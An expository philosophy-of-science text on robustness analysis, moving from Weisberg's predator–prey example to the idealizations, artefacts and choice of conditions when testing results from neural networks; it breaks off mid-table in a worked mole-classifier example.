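Weisberg describes robustness analysis as a procedure with four steps, some of which can overlap.

The modeller first checks whether a group of similar but distinct models share a result. The group must be diverse enough that the agreement does not depend on an arbitrary choice of models. In this example, all the models produce the Volterra principle, but not all of them produce endless cycles.

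The next step is to find the structure that produces the shared result. This is easy in the three sets of equations. The number of prey is the only variable that affects each predator's catch, so the predators' death rate determines the number of prey at equilibrium. The prey's growth rate then limits how many predators they can support. An agent-based model has no such equation to inspect, so the modeller has to judge whether rules about hungry wolves amount to the same structure. Weisberg accepts that this judgement sometimes relies on experience.

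The third step is to interpret the mathematics in terms of the target system. Up to this point V and P are only variables in an equation. The modeller now has to decide that V stands for sardines or aphids, and that δ stands for fishing or pesticide. Together, these steps yield a robust theorem, a conditional claim with a shared structure in the "if" part and a shared result in the "then" part. For predators and prey it runs roughly as follows:

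*Other things equal, if the growth rate of the prey mostly controls how many predators there are, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls how many prey there are, then a poison that kills both will increase the prey and reduce the predators.*

The last step, which Weisberg calls stability analysis, is to find out what the vague phrase "other things equal" covers. The modeller changes the situation slightly, in as many ways as possible, and looks for conditions that break the link between structure and result. Ideally, a list of those conditions would eventually replace the phrase. The list would include the heavy doses that wiped out the predators in the ceiling model.

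Räz supplies another entry, in which prey reproduce faster when there are more of them, perhaps because they find mates more easily. Suppose the growth rate per head is 1 at 25 prey and 1.3 at 35, and the rest of the basic model stays the same. The poison still moves the equilibrium from 25 prey to 35, but the number of predators rises from 10 to (1.3 − 0.2)/0.1 = 11. This equilibrium is unstable, so the populations would not stay near it.

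Fights between predators produce a stable exception. Suppose that, in the basic model, each predator's death rate rises by 0.15 for every predator in the area. Poison then reduces the predators from 10 to 8 and the prey from 100 to 95. The remaining predators fight less, which saves more of them than the poison kills, so they need fewer prey to keep up their numbers.

In their 2008 paper, Weisberg and Reisman replaced the theorem's "if" part with a simpler condition called negative coupling. It requires only that more predators mean fewer prey and that more prey mean more predators. Both exceptions satisfy this condition, yet the result fails in both, so Räz concludes that the 2008 version is wrong as it stands. The 2006 version does better with the fighting predators, because the poison is no longer the main influence on their death rate. But its "mostly" is so vague that someone could use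 it to explain away any exception. Räz proves a weaker result for his general model, concerning only the ratio of predators to prey. That ratio falls in both exceptions, from 0.40 to 0.31 and from 0.10 to 0.08.

Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, doubt that the three kinds of variation can contribute to a single theorem. When modellers vary only the parameters, they keep the structure fixed, so they cannot claim to have discovered that the variants share it. When they vary the assumptions, they still choose a family of models beforehand, and the shared structure may simply reflect that choice. Here, every set of equations let the catch depend on prey alone, and adding fighting among the predators, a change outside that family, can reverse the effect on the prey. It is safer to report separately what each kind of variation established, and over what range, than to call the principle robust without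 qualification.

Weisberg argues that robust theorems are likely to be true, which other philosophers dispute. But even a true theorem would not by itself explain the Adriatic catches, because it applies only if its conditions hold. A fisheries biologist would still have to check that the numbers of predatory fish depended on how fast the prey population could grow, and that nothing else, such as a change in which species the boats targeted, had altered the statistics during the war.

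## Stating the result and its idealizations when the model is a neural network

Anyone who reads the predator–prey equations can see some of their idealizations, such as predators that never get full. A neural network also consists of exact equations, but reading them shows little about what they simplify or leave out. An analyst has to identify the idealizations from how people built, trained and used the network. They also depend on what the network is a model of, so the analyst should write that down first.

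### What the network is a model of

In some research, a network is a model of a brain or another natural system. Neuroscientists compare the layers of image-recognition networks with recordings from the visual areas of monkeys' brains, and biologists use networks to predict how proteins fold. The idealizations are the ways the network differs from the natural system. For example, a unit in a network is far simpler than a nerve cell. *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models* (2022) uses the philosophy of idealization to make sense of this lack of realism. On this view, unrealistic units, like the square cells in Schelling's checkerboard, are a reason to dismiss a model only if its result depends on them.

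A small or specially trained network can also be a model of a larger AI system. Most researchers cannot afford to retrain a commercial chatbot from scratch, so they may train a much smaller network and experiment on that. The chatbot is then the target system. The idealizations include the small network's size, its shorter training and any behaviour the researchers deliberately trained into it.

When someone explains a network, the network itself becomes the target system. Freiesleben and Grote's main example is a network that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. Someone might summarize its millions of weights in a short rule, such as "the cloudier the lungs, the more likely an infection". The rule is a model of the network, and the rule's idealizations are whatever it leaves out.

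The same feature can be an idealization in one of these cases and a fact about the target system in another. For example, programs that classify photographs of moles often shrink each photograph to a fixed number of pixels. This is a distortion that may erase fine detail if the target system is skin, but if the target system is the program, the shrinking is part of what an explanation has to describe correctly.

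Mistakes are easy to make when two of these cases occur together. A doctor who reads the rule about cloudy lungs and draws a conclusion about COVID-19 is using the rule as a model of the network and the network as a model of the disease. The rule may describe the network accurately while the network responds to something other than the disease. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even if the network is reliable, a faithful description of it provides only a weak kind of understanding. The doctor learns which features go together, but not how they produce the outcome.

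### One trained network or the whole pipeline

The statement of the result under test also needs a clear subject. "This network finds 90 per cent of infections" is about one set of weights, while "Networks trained in this way find 90 per cent of infections" is about a training pipeline. A hospital buying the network needs the first claim to be true, whereas a scientist who wants to know how much X-rays can reveal needs something closer to the second.

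Researchers often test one trained network but write as if they had tested the training procedure. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *The MultiBERTs* for BERT, a language model from Google. Repeating the training of such a model can substantially change its performance, so they released 25 copies trained with settings similar to the original's, each with its own starting weights and order of training data.

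The subject of the claim determines which conditions belong on the list. Freiesleben and Grote point out that a varied condition must come before the result in the pipeline, since otherwise changing it could not affect the result. The random seed is an obvious condition to vary when the claim is about the pipeline, but not when it is about one finished network, because a new seed would produce a different network. In that case, the analyst can still vary what comes after training, such as the hospital that supplies the images.

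The tolerance should be a number where possible, and the amount of data limits how small it can usefully be. If the test images include 200 infected patients and the network finds 90 per cent of them, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about two percentage points. With a tolerance of one point, the result could easily appear fragile just because the test used different patients.

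### Why the predator–prey procedure has to change

In Weisberg's procedure, the modeler looks for a structure that several models share and interprets it in terms of the target system. Freiesleben and Grote describe three differences between machine learning and the simple mathematical models for which philosophers developed this procedure.

One difference is that machine learning practitioners value prediction over representation. They care whether a network captures the structure of its target system only if doing so improves its predictions. D'Ancona would have learned nothing about fish from Volterra's equations if V had not stood for prey. An X-ray classifier can be useful to a hospital even if nobody knows what its weights stand for, but then the analyst has nothing to interpret.

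Networks are also opaque, which makes it hard to find a structure that several of them share. Kieval (2026) explains in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that size is only part of the problem. Networks now considered very small typically have tens of millions of adjustable numbers. A linear model can also be too large to take in at once, but it is still readable because each coefficient shows how the prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on many others, and a single unit may respond to a mixture of unrelated features. An analyst could look up every number without finding a relationship like "the predators' death rate determines the number of prey".

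The third difference is that machine-learning engineers usually test one model on varied data, whereas Weisberg's procedure compares many models. When engineers have several networks, they typically combine the outputs in an ensemble. Suppose three networks put the probability that a patient is infected at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. A simple average gives 0.7, which may be a better prediction than any of the three. But the average doesn't show that the networks disagreed, and someone doing a robustness analysis would try to find out why the third one differed.

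Two of these differences are habits that researchers can change. Sellam and colleagues released their 25 copies so that others could compare them. Neuroscientists who use a network as a model of the brain do care about representation, and Kieval sets their work aside as a special case. Opacity is harder to avoid, because it comes from the networks themselves.

Results about networks also differ in that they come mostly from training runs, not derivations. In the basic predator–prey model, a single formula covered all positive values of the parameters. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so exact analysis should be possible in principle. In practice, networks have too many parameters and too many nested functions. The loss can also have many low points, and training may end in any of them. Most successful results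 in AI therefore come from experiments, and researchers often cannot use existing theory to specify in advance when a network will remain reliable. To find out what happens with half the training data, someone usually has to train the network again, and the answer covers only the amounts of data tried.

The list of assumptions is much longer when the model is a neural network. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) argues that it has to include the starting weights and the training data. If researchers knew that the outcome depended only on a few simple rules, they could list those rules and ignore the rest. Scientists who use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of calculating by repeated random sampling, are often in roughly this position. They may have no proof that the calculation will settle on a stable answer, but they have rules of thumb and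 diagnostic tests that show fairly accurately when it does. Despite considerable effort, nobody has found similar rules for deep networks, so researchers cannot tell which details matter.

Scorzato's list may be longer than a particular result requires. Two networks can have different weights and still detect the same proportion of infections. If 25 seeds all give a proportion within the tolerance, the analyst has some reason to stop treating the seed as an assumption behind that result. The seed would have to stay on the list for a different result, such as a claim about which part of the lung the network responds to, until someone had tested that result across seeds too.

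### Do networks represent anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether neural networks represent anything. If a network does not represent a target system, it is hard to see how it could distort or simplify one, so the answer affects what an analyst should list as idealizations.

Kieval's paper replies to the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argued in 2023 that deep networks represent their targets in much the same way as highly idealized toy models. A toy model is an extremely simple model, such as Schelling's checkerboard. Sullivan thinks sceptics about networks rely on too rigid an idea of representation, in which a model has to resemble its target or share its structure. Schelling's board looks nothing like Chicago, but people can learn from it if they know how to translate facts about the board into claims about cities. For example, they might translate "the board always ends up segregated"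 into "cities whose residents have mild preferences are susceptible to segregation". Sullivan holds that a network can represent moles or proteins if people can interpret it in a similar way.

Kieval agrees that interpretation matters, and that engineers make idealizing assumptions when they choose an architecture or process data. But he objects that people who use generic networks do not do the interpretive work that toy models involve. Modellers who use the predator–prey equations divide the model into parts and assign each to something in the sea. People who use a generic network feed in the data and read off a prediction. Their inference is simply "the model says P, therefore C", where C is a claim about the target.

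Kieval makes the objection more precise with an account by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, on which an inference from a model needs five kinds of support. Modellers have to derive a claim from the model, interpret the model's parts, show that the model, interpreted in this way, can answer their question, justify their measurements, and rule out facts that would defeat the conclusion. He grants that people who work with networks can derive predictions, show relevance and justify measurements, but he finds that they generally do not interpret the parts.

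Sullivan's supporters could answer that researchers now have tools for interpreting trained networks, for example by finding where a network encodes a particular feature. Kieval responds that these tools mainly explain the network. Showing that a classifier uses information about cloudy lungs does not necessarily give anyone a representation of COVID-19 they can reason with.

Kieval's own solution is to build knowledge of the target system into the architecture. One of his examples is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers used the triangle inequality to constrain the distances it estimates between amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. If one amino acid is 4 units from a second, and the second is 3 units from a third, the first and third cannot be more than 7 units apart. Nobody can say what each weight in AlphaFold2 stands for, but the constraint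 gives some reason to expect that the network has learned real structure. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization" and regards the support it gives as provisional.

On Sullivan's view, an analyst can list a network's idealizations much as they would list those of Schelling's model. For each one, the analyst names a feature of the target system and states how the data, architecture or training distorts it. The analyst should also write down how to translate facts about the network into claims about the target, because a result could depend on a bad translation.

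On Kieval's view, this works only for networks whose design draws on knowledge of the target. The weights of a generic network do not misdescribe anything, because nobody has said what they describe. For such a network, the list would consist mainly of choices about data and implementation, and a result can still be an artefact of those choices. If the architecture contains a theoretical constraint, it belongs on the list too. The triangle inequality is true of real distances, but designers could impose a false constraint, and the network's results might then reflect their mistake.

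Both lists would include most of the same conditions, but a fragile result would mean different things on the two views. Suppose a mole classifier's outputs change when engineers stop shrinking the photographs. On Sullivan's view, the analyst can conclude that the shrinking probably removed something important about skin. On Kieval's view, if the network is generic, the analyst can conclude only that its outputs depend on image size, and would need other evidence to say anything about skin.

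### Testing simulations that nobody can check in full

Scientists worked with opaque models before deep learning became common. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss computer simulations with too many steps for any person to follow and check. They argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Robustness analysis is one of their four sources of evidence for reliability. The others are checks of the program against its equations and against observations, the track record of the techniques, and expert judgement. They focus on simulations but think much of their argument extends to other uses of computers.

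In one example of robustness analysis, Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represents individual people and their contacts in detail. The other divides the population into areas and, apart from differences between age groups, treats everyone in an area as equally likely to meet. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but 5 to 10 per cent more of the population was infected in the second. The timing is therefore robust to this change, but the epidemic's size is robust only if a difference of 10 per cent is acceptable.

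Ajelli and colleagues could also trace the difference in sizes to even mixing, which one simulation explicitly assumed. If two neural networks disagreed by 10 per cent, there might be no such assumption to explain the difference.

Durán and Formanek take the agreement on timing as a good reason to believe that both simulations capture the timing of a real epidemic. Agreement alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because both simulations started from identical initial conditions, and a mistake in those could have shifted both peaks by the same amount.

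They also insist that researchers need reasons to trust the tools behind a simulation. For example, if a faulty random-number generator lays out the starting board in Schelling's model, nobody should trust the segregation that follows. Programs that train neural networks also use such a generator to set the starting weights, so the software is another possible source of artefacts.

### Buckner's call for a theory of artefacts

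Nobody has catalogued the kinds of artefact that neural networks produce, so an analyst who suspects one has little guidance. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls for such a catalogue. He starts with the faint noise that can fool an image classifier. Researchers first assumed that networks were vulnerable to this noise because they had memorized accidents of their training data. But Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on manipulated images also did well on ordinary ones. When they removed from the training images the patterns that people cannot recognize, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate, so at least some of these patterns help to predict the right label.

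A pattern can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact, so high accuracy on new data does not show that these patterns are real features of moles or pandas. Buckner compares them with lens flare, the streaks and rings that a bright light leaves on a photograph. Lens flare is not random, and it helps a viewer work out where the light was. But much of its appearance comes from the lens, and someone who took it for an object in the scene would be wrong.

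Buckner holds that whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what the investigator wants to know. Lens flare is a nuisance to most photographers, but the director J.J. Abrams used it deliberately in a *Star Trek* film. This is another reason to write down the result being tested before listing what might have produced it.

Buckner's best example of a known artefact in deep learning is a checkerboard pattern in computer-generated images. Many networks that generate images use an operation called deconvolution to enlarge a small grid of numbers. Deconvolution spreads each number over several positions in the larger grid, and the stride is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring spreads. Buckner traces the pattern to an interaction between the stride and the statistics of the data.

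Suppose each number in one row of the image spreads over three positions and the stride is two, so the spreads overlap at every second position. If all the numbers and weights are 1, the output away from the edges is 2, 1, 2, 1, and so on, which turns an even grey into stripes. In two dimensions, the values are 4, 2 and 1, and they form a checkerboard. If each number in the row spreads over four positions instead, every position away from the edges receives two contributions and the stripes disappear. Training can also find weights that cancel the pattern, but the operation does not guarantee that it will.

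Buckner wants researchers to trace other artefacts to their causes in the same way, by finding out which choices of architecture and settings tend to produce which features. He also recommends training many different networks on the same data and giving more credence to features that appear in all of them. But he recognizes that researchers do not know which settings to vary until they know which settings produce which features.

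Buckner's remaining suggestion is to intervene. If scientists could change a feature that a network had found in proteins, and the proteins then folded differently, they would have strong evidence that the feature was real. A reliable sign can fail this test. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine. The shimmering patterns he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees. Buckner does not require intervention of every science, since some may have to rely on finding the same pattern in many situations.

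### An inventory of idealizations

No one has yet compiled the kind of complete catalogue Buckner wants, but going through the pipeline stage by stage produces a usable list, as the table does for the X-ray classifier. A network that models a brain or a larger AI system would need further entries for the ways its training differs from the target's. Freiesleben and Grote note that decisions about the task can affect every later stage, but that researchers have hardly studied this influence.

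| Pipeline stage | Typical simplification | How a result could depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | One yes-or-no label stands for an illness that varies in severity | High accuracy may come from severe cases and not extend to mild ones |
| Collecting data | Patients at a few hospitals stand for all patients | The network may respond to something else that infected patients at those hospitals have in common |
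| Preparing data | Engineers shrink the images and add mirror-image copies | Shrinking may erase small signs of disease, and mirroring ignores differences between the left and right of the chest |
| Choosing the architecture | Engineers reuse a general design from another task | The design may make some patterns easier to learn than others |
| Training | One seed and one set of optimizer settings stand for all reasonable choices | Another run may produce a network that relies on different features |
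| Selecting a network | The network with the best score stands for the method | The best score among many may be partly luck |
| Testing and use | Past patients stand for future ones | New variants of the virus may change what an infection looks like |
| Explaining | A simple rule stands for the network | The explanation may describe the rule better than the network |

The entry for collecting data shows how much detail an analyst needs. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a training set in which most of the infected patients are women, so the network learns to treat pelvis shape as a sign of COVID-19. Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 1,000 infected patients, 800 of them women, and 1,000 uninfected patients, 200 of them women. If a network trained on these images relies only on pelvis shape, it classifies 80 per cent of the patients correctly.

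The result under test is that networks trained on this hospital's images can classify 80 per cent of patients correctly, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The engineers vary the proportion of women in each of the two groups of patients on whom they test the network, from the hospital's own proportions to equal proportions in both groups. The idealization is that this hospital's patients represent patients in general.

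To see how the result could depend on that idealization, consider a network that responds only to sex and labels every woman infected and every man uninfected. It is right about 800 infected women and 800 uninfected men, which is 80 per cent of the 2,000 patients. If p is the proportion of women among the infected and q the proportion among the uninfected, and the two groups are the same size, its accuracy is

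(p + 1 − q)/2.

When the proportions are equal, the accuracy is 50 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The usual test would not reveal this. Engineers split the images at random into training and test sets, so both have roughly the same imbalance, and the network that responds only to sex also scores about 80 per cent on the test images. The entry should therefore record the proportions of women in the hospital's data and state the accuracy expected under each possibility on a test set with equal proportions. Accuracy should fall to about 50 per cent if the network responds only to sex, and stay between 75 and 85 per cent if the result is robust to this condition.

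## Choosing which conditions to vary

A full inventory of the conditions for a neural network can run to hundreds of entries, and an analyst can test only a few of them. The analyst's choice of conditions can determine in advance whether the result counts as robust.

### The selection problem

Almost any result holds under some changes to its model and fails under others. The Volterra principle, for example, still holds when the model adds a ceiling on the prey population, but it can fail when predators fight each other. An analyst who tests only the ceiling and another who tests only the fighting can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

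The definition of robustness does not specify which condition to vary or over what range, so the analyst has to choose both. Someone who wants to call a result robust can choose a condition that has little influence, or narrow the range until only harmless changes remain. Someone who wants to call it fragile can make a change that would ruin almost any result, such as setting every weight in a network to zero. An engineer's specification prevents this by setting the condition and range, but a scientific model seldom comes with one.

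To choose well which conditions to vary, a modeller seems to need the knowledge of the target system that people build models to get. In one extension of Schelling's checkerboard, agents judge a neighbourhood by looking R squares in every direction. Suppose that some result holds for every R, from one square to the length of the board. Houkes and colleagues point out that this supports a conclusion about a real city only if the modeller has reason to think that the correct model of the city is among those tested. If real residents judge an area by its schools, no value of R describes them. The modeller therefore has to know something about how people judge neighbourhoods, which the model was partly meant to clarify.

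The problem is only partly circular, because people usually know something about a target system before they understand it. They may know that an assumption is false, or they may be able to list the possibilities without knowing which one is true of the system. The proposed rules for choosing conditions differ mainly in which kind of partial knowledge they use.

### Changing what is known to be false

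A modeller can start by varying the assumptions they know to be false. Houkes and colleagues describe a version of this rule from Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni's work on economic models. It distinguishes substantial assumptions, which have empirical support and describe the causes at work, from tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics easier or possible. The modeller keeps the substantial assumptions and varies the tractability assumptions. If the result stays the same, it does not depend on the particular false assumption that the modeller varied, though it may still be false.

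*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) tests models of how scientists divide up research. It argues that certain assumptions in these models are unrealistic, then weakens them in agent-based simulations. The models' results were not robust, and under some conditions they reversed.

A neuroscientist could apply the rule to a network that models the visual areas of the brain. Units in most networks pass on continuous numbers, whereas nerve cells mostly communicate in brief pulses, so the neuroscientist could train a version with pulsing units and check whether the result still holds.

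But the pulses are only one of many differences. The network also has no equivalent of sleep, and it may have been trained on a million labelled photographs. A false assumption may not matter, so the rule produces a long list with no order of priority. The rule also doesn't cover the choice of optimizer for an X-ray classifier, which is neither true nor false of lungs but could still affect the result.

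The rule is weakest where little is known about the target system. *A robustness approach to theory building* (Irvine, Roberts and Kirby, 2013) discusses this problem in cognitive science, where researchers often cannot tell which simplifications suit their question and which are highly misleading. It recommends looking for results that appear across models, simulations and experiments.

Irvine and colleagues use the example of compositional structure, in which the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. A language with words for three colours and three shapes can describe nine objects with six words. They report that this structure emerges in different kinds of studies of how languages pass from learner to learner, but only if the language has to be both learnable and expressive. This is plausible because learners with unlimited practice could memorize nine unrelated words,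 and learners who never had to tell the objects apart could use one word for everything.

With this approach, nobody has to know beforehand which simplification distorts the results, because simulations and experiments simplify in different ways. But someone still has to choose the studies, and those studies may share a flaw. For example, laboratory volunteers already speak a compositional language and could carry its structure into the experiment.

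### Ruling out a rival explanation

In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown noticed that particles of pollen from one plant jiggled in water. He wondered whether the pollen's unusual size and shape caused the motion, so he tried other plants, and their particles moved too. To test whether the cause was some force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, which also moved. Physicists eventually attributed the motion to the molecules of the liquid.

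In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach treats Brown's experiments as a pattern for robustness analysis in general. The analyst names a rival explanation of the result and looks for a change for which the two explanations predict different outcomes. If molecules cause the motion, powdered stone should move, and if a vital force causes it, the stone should stay still. The experiments do not have to differ much overall. Brown could keep the water and the microscope and change only the powder, and this small change was a better test than a large one for which both explanations would have predicted the same outcome.

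Schupbach's analysis also helps to decide which rival to test first. Let h be the probability of the favoured explanation before the test, and c the probability that neither it nor the rival is correct. Let q be the chance of getting the same result again if neither is correct. If the favoured explanation makes that result almost certain and the rival makes it almost impossible, and the two cannot both be true, then getting it raises the probability of the favoured explanation to about

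h / (h + cq).

Suppose h is 0.5, the rival has a probability of 0.3, c is 0.2 and q is 1. The test then raises the probability of the favoured explanation from 0.5 to 0.71. If the rival's probability were only 0.02, and c were therefore 0.48, the same outcome would raise the favoured explanation's probability only to 0.51, so ruling out a far-fetched rival is hardly worth the effort.

In the X-ray example, the favoured explanation might be that the network responds to the lungs. A rival explanation is that it uses a letter one hospital prints in the corner of its images, which is correlated with infection because that hospital treated most of the infected patients. The engineers can cover the corner of every image and retrain the network. If the original network relied on the letter, accuracy should fall.

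This rule can eliminate only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. That is a serious limitation with networks, because people cannot see some of the patterns that networks use.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that the rule also fails when modellers want to show that a result holds in the target system but their models contradict each other about that system. The fact that a vaccine would end a real epidemic does not by itself explain why an epidemic ends in a computer model, whereas the existence of molecules does explain why Brown's particles moved. The explanation of the model's result must also include the claim that the models are adequate for the question, and not just by luck.

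Harris applies this to two climate models that represent cloud formation in incompatible ways but agree that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 2 °C of warming. If this difference matters, at most one model can be right for good reasons, so the explanation that both are adequate is false. If it does not matter, the models were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts otherwise. Harris concludes that scientists who do not know whether the difference matters cannot use the rule either.

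That last step seems mistaken. Scientists who don't know whether the clouds matter should give some probability to the clouds making no difference and both models being adequate, and some to the warming being an artefact of the first model's clouds. They should expect different results from the second model in each case, so running it does test one possibility against the other. Harris's objection works only against scientists who already know whether the clouds matter, and they have little reason to vary them.

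### Covering the possibilities

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova posed a dilemma for using robustness analysis to support claims about the world. If all the models in a set contain false assumptions, their agreement shows only what happens in imaginary situations. If the modeller can replace the false assumptions with true ones, the corrected model is enough on its own. Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, reply that a modeller can sometimes deal with the false assumptions as a group. If the models cover every possibility and all give the same result, one of them must be right about the target system, so the result holds even if the modeller doesn't know which.

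Fuller and Schulz use the depth of the ocean as an example. A model of waves might assume that the sea floor is flat and lies at a depth of d metres. The standard formula for the speed of small waves of length L is

speed = √[(gL/2π) × tanh(2πd/L)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the water gets deeper. For waves 100 metres long, the speed is about 12.5 metres per second at every depth from 50 metres to the bottom of the deepest trench. An oceanographer who wants the speed of these waves in the open sea can rely on this figure without knowing the depth.

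The method fails if the true situation is not in the set. In water 10 metres deep, the same waves travel at only 9.3 metres per second, so waves that approach a sloping beach at an angle slow down at one end first and turn towards the shore. No model with a flat floor would show them turning, at any depth. Fuller and Schulz accept that if variation in depth may matter, the modeller has to include it among the possibilities.

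An analyst can cover every possible proportion of infected patients at a future hospital, because the proportion must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 per cent of infected patients and 90 per cent of uninfected ones. It then classifies 90 per cent of all patients correctly, whatever the proportion. But the claim that most of the patients it flags are infected fails when the proportion is low. If 10 patients in 1,000 are infected, the network flags 9 of them along with 99 uninfected patients, so only about 8 per cent of those flagged are infected.

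Even this covers only one kind of difference between hospitals. If infections are milder at the new hospital, the network may detect fewer than 90 per cent of them. Many other conditions, such as architecture, can't be covered completely because nobody can list every possibility.

### Conditions of use, multiverses and screening

When a network is going to be a product, the analyst can vary the conditions that users are likely to meet, as Taguchi did with his noise factors. For an X-ray classifier that twelve clinics plan to buy, the engineers could record the machines, settings and patient ages at each clinic, and test the network over those ranges. They can choose the ranges this way without understanding how the network works. But a network that relies on a letter printed on the X-rays would pass if all twelve clinics printed it in the same way. The test shows whether the network will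 work at those clinics, but not whether its accuracy comes from the lungs. A scientific claim about disease also has no customers from whom to get the ranges.

In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology and statistics, researchers list the defensible options at each step and run every combination. An X-ray team might have three ways to crop the images, four ways to treat uncertain diagnoses, and two ways to divide the patients between training and testing, which makes 24 analyses. Reporting all of them prevents the team from publishing only the most flattering one. Comparing them can also reveal that a result fails only when two particular choices are combined.

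Someone still has to decide which options are defensible, so much of the selection problem remains. The share of analyses that agree is also not a probability. Suppose a result holds with one way of cropping and fails with another, so that half the analyses support it. If the team adds two slight variants of the first way and the result holds with those too, the share rises to three-quarters, even though the team has learned almost nothing about X-rays.

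Analysts who have too many conditions to study in detail can also use a quick sensitivity analysis to find the influential ones, and then study only those. For example, engineers could train small networks for a short time under each of forty conditions, and then train full-sized networks under the five that changed the result most. This screening requires little knowledge of the target system, but a small network may be sensitive to different conditions from a large one, and a condition that has no effect alone may matter in combination with another. Screening also misses any influential condition that the analysts didn't think to list.

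### When an assumption cannot change alone

All of these rules assume that an analyst can change the chosen condition without changing much else. Some philosophers object that this is often impossible, especially when an assumption is there to make the mathematics work.

Some idealizations are hard to vary on their own. Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry concentrates in some regions assumes that goods in transit melt like an iceberg, losing a fixed fraction over each unit of distance. If a tenth melts every 100 kilometres, a factory has to send 1.11 tonnes to deliver one tonne 100 kilometres away, 1.23 tonnes for 200 kilometres and 1.37 for 300. Each further stretch costs more than the last, which critics consider unrealistic. But the iceberg assumption also removes the need to model a transport industry and keeps the equations for demand simple, so an economist who inserts a more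 realistic cost has to change other parts of the model too. If the new model gives a different result, it may be unclear which change is responsible.

Large models can have this problem even when nobody set out to change several things. Harris reports O'Loughlin's argument that existing climate models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot rule out one particular rival explanation.

Changing one condition can also force a change in another when training a neural network. A batch is the group of examples that the training program uses for each adjustment of the weights. With 50,000 images, one pass through the data makes 1,000 adjustments if each batch has 50 images, but only 500 if each has 100. An engineer who doubles the batch size must therefore either halve the number of adjustments or double the number of passes.

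The engineer can double the batch size both ways. If the result survives both, it does not matter that the conditions cannot change separately. Where no such pair of tests exists, as in Krugman's model, agreement between very different models is still informative. If industry also concentrates in a model without iceberg transport costs, those costs are not necessary for the result, although they could still produce it in the original model. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because any of the differences between the models could be responsible for it.

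Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, makes the stronger claim that many of the best scientific models cannot be divided, as many accounts of modelling assume, into accurate parts that account for the model's success and distorted parts that affect only things that do not matter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for example, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. Its derivation assumes, among other things, that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another. Rice holds that no separate part of the law accurately describes real gases, because these false assumptions make it possible to apply the mathematics.

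Idealizations can also distort things that matter. The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, which predicts how common each combination of gene variants will be, assumes an infinite population. Chance then has no effect on how common the variants are, although it does in every real population.

If Rice is right, modelers cannot choose which conditions to vary by first separating a model's accurate parts from its distorted ones. He says Weisberg's procedure requires this separation when modelers match the models' shared structure to a structure in the world.

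One reply is that a robustness analysis can be useful without this step. Van der Waals' equation for gases, unlike the ideal gas law, allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, it gives a pressure only 0.4 per cent below the ideal gas law's at a volume of 25 litres, but about 20 per cent below at half a litre. An engineer can learn from this comparison when the simpler law is safe to use, even if neither equation has a purely accurate part.

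An idealization that distorts something important is also worth varying. In a population of 50 animals, chance typically moves the frequency of a gene variant from 50 per cent by about 5 percentage points in one generation. With 5,000 animals, it typically moves it by about half a point. Varying the population size shows how far a biologist can trust a model that assumes an infinite population, at least for one generation.

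Rice accepts that some models may decompose, and that this is convenient. His argument is strongest against the inference that a result which survives many changes must come from what the models share, and that what they share must be true. An analyst who cannot defend that inference should claim only that the result holds over the conditions tested.

### Why networks make the choice harder

A network has far more settings than Volterra's equations have parameters. Twenty settings with three options each allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Analysts also leave many assumptions off their lists because the software fills in a default value or rounds numbers in a particular way. Retraining is slow too. If one run takes a day, fifty runs on the same machine take about seven weeks.

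Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how different two networks are. Comparing their weights can exaggerate the difference, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. But two networks may classify the same X-rays correctly when one responds to the lungs and the other to a printed letter, so comparing outputs can miss a difference.

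Without such a measure, nobody can say how far apart the networks in a test are, or whether they cover much of the possible range. Harris raises the same problem for climate models. Two models that are alike in most respects but treat clouds differently may cover more of the relevant uncertainty than two that differ widely in unimportant ways. "Robust across very different networks" is therefore vague, and a list of the differences between the networks is more informative.

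### A worked choice

Suppose a team trains networks to distinguish malignant moles from harmless ones in 20,000 photographs. The networks are right 86 per cent of the time with colour photographs and 80 per cent with grey copies. The team concludes that the colour of a mole carries information about cancer that its shape and brightness do not. The result under test is the six-percentage-point gap, which can shrink to three points and still be within the tolerance.

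The team wants to know what causes the gap, so Schupbach's rule suits the question best. For each candidate condition, the team asks how that condition could produce the gap if mole colour carried no extra information.

| Candidate condition | How it could produce the gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the diagnoses | Doctors judged the moles partly by colour, and the networks learned the doctors' habits | Keep |
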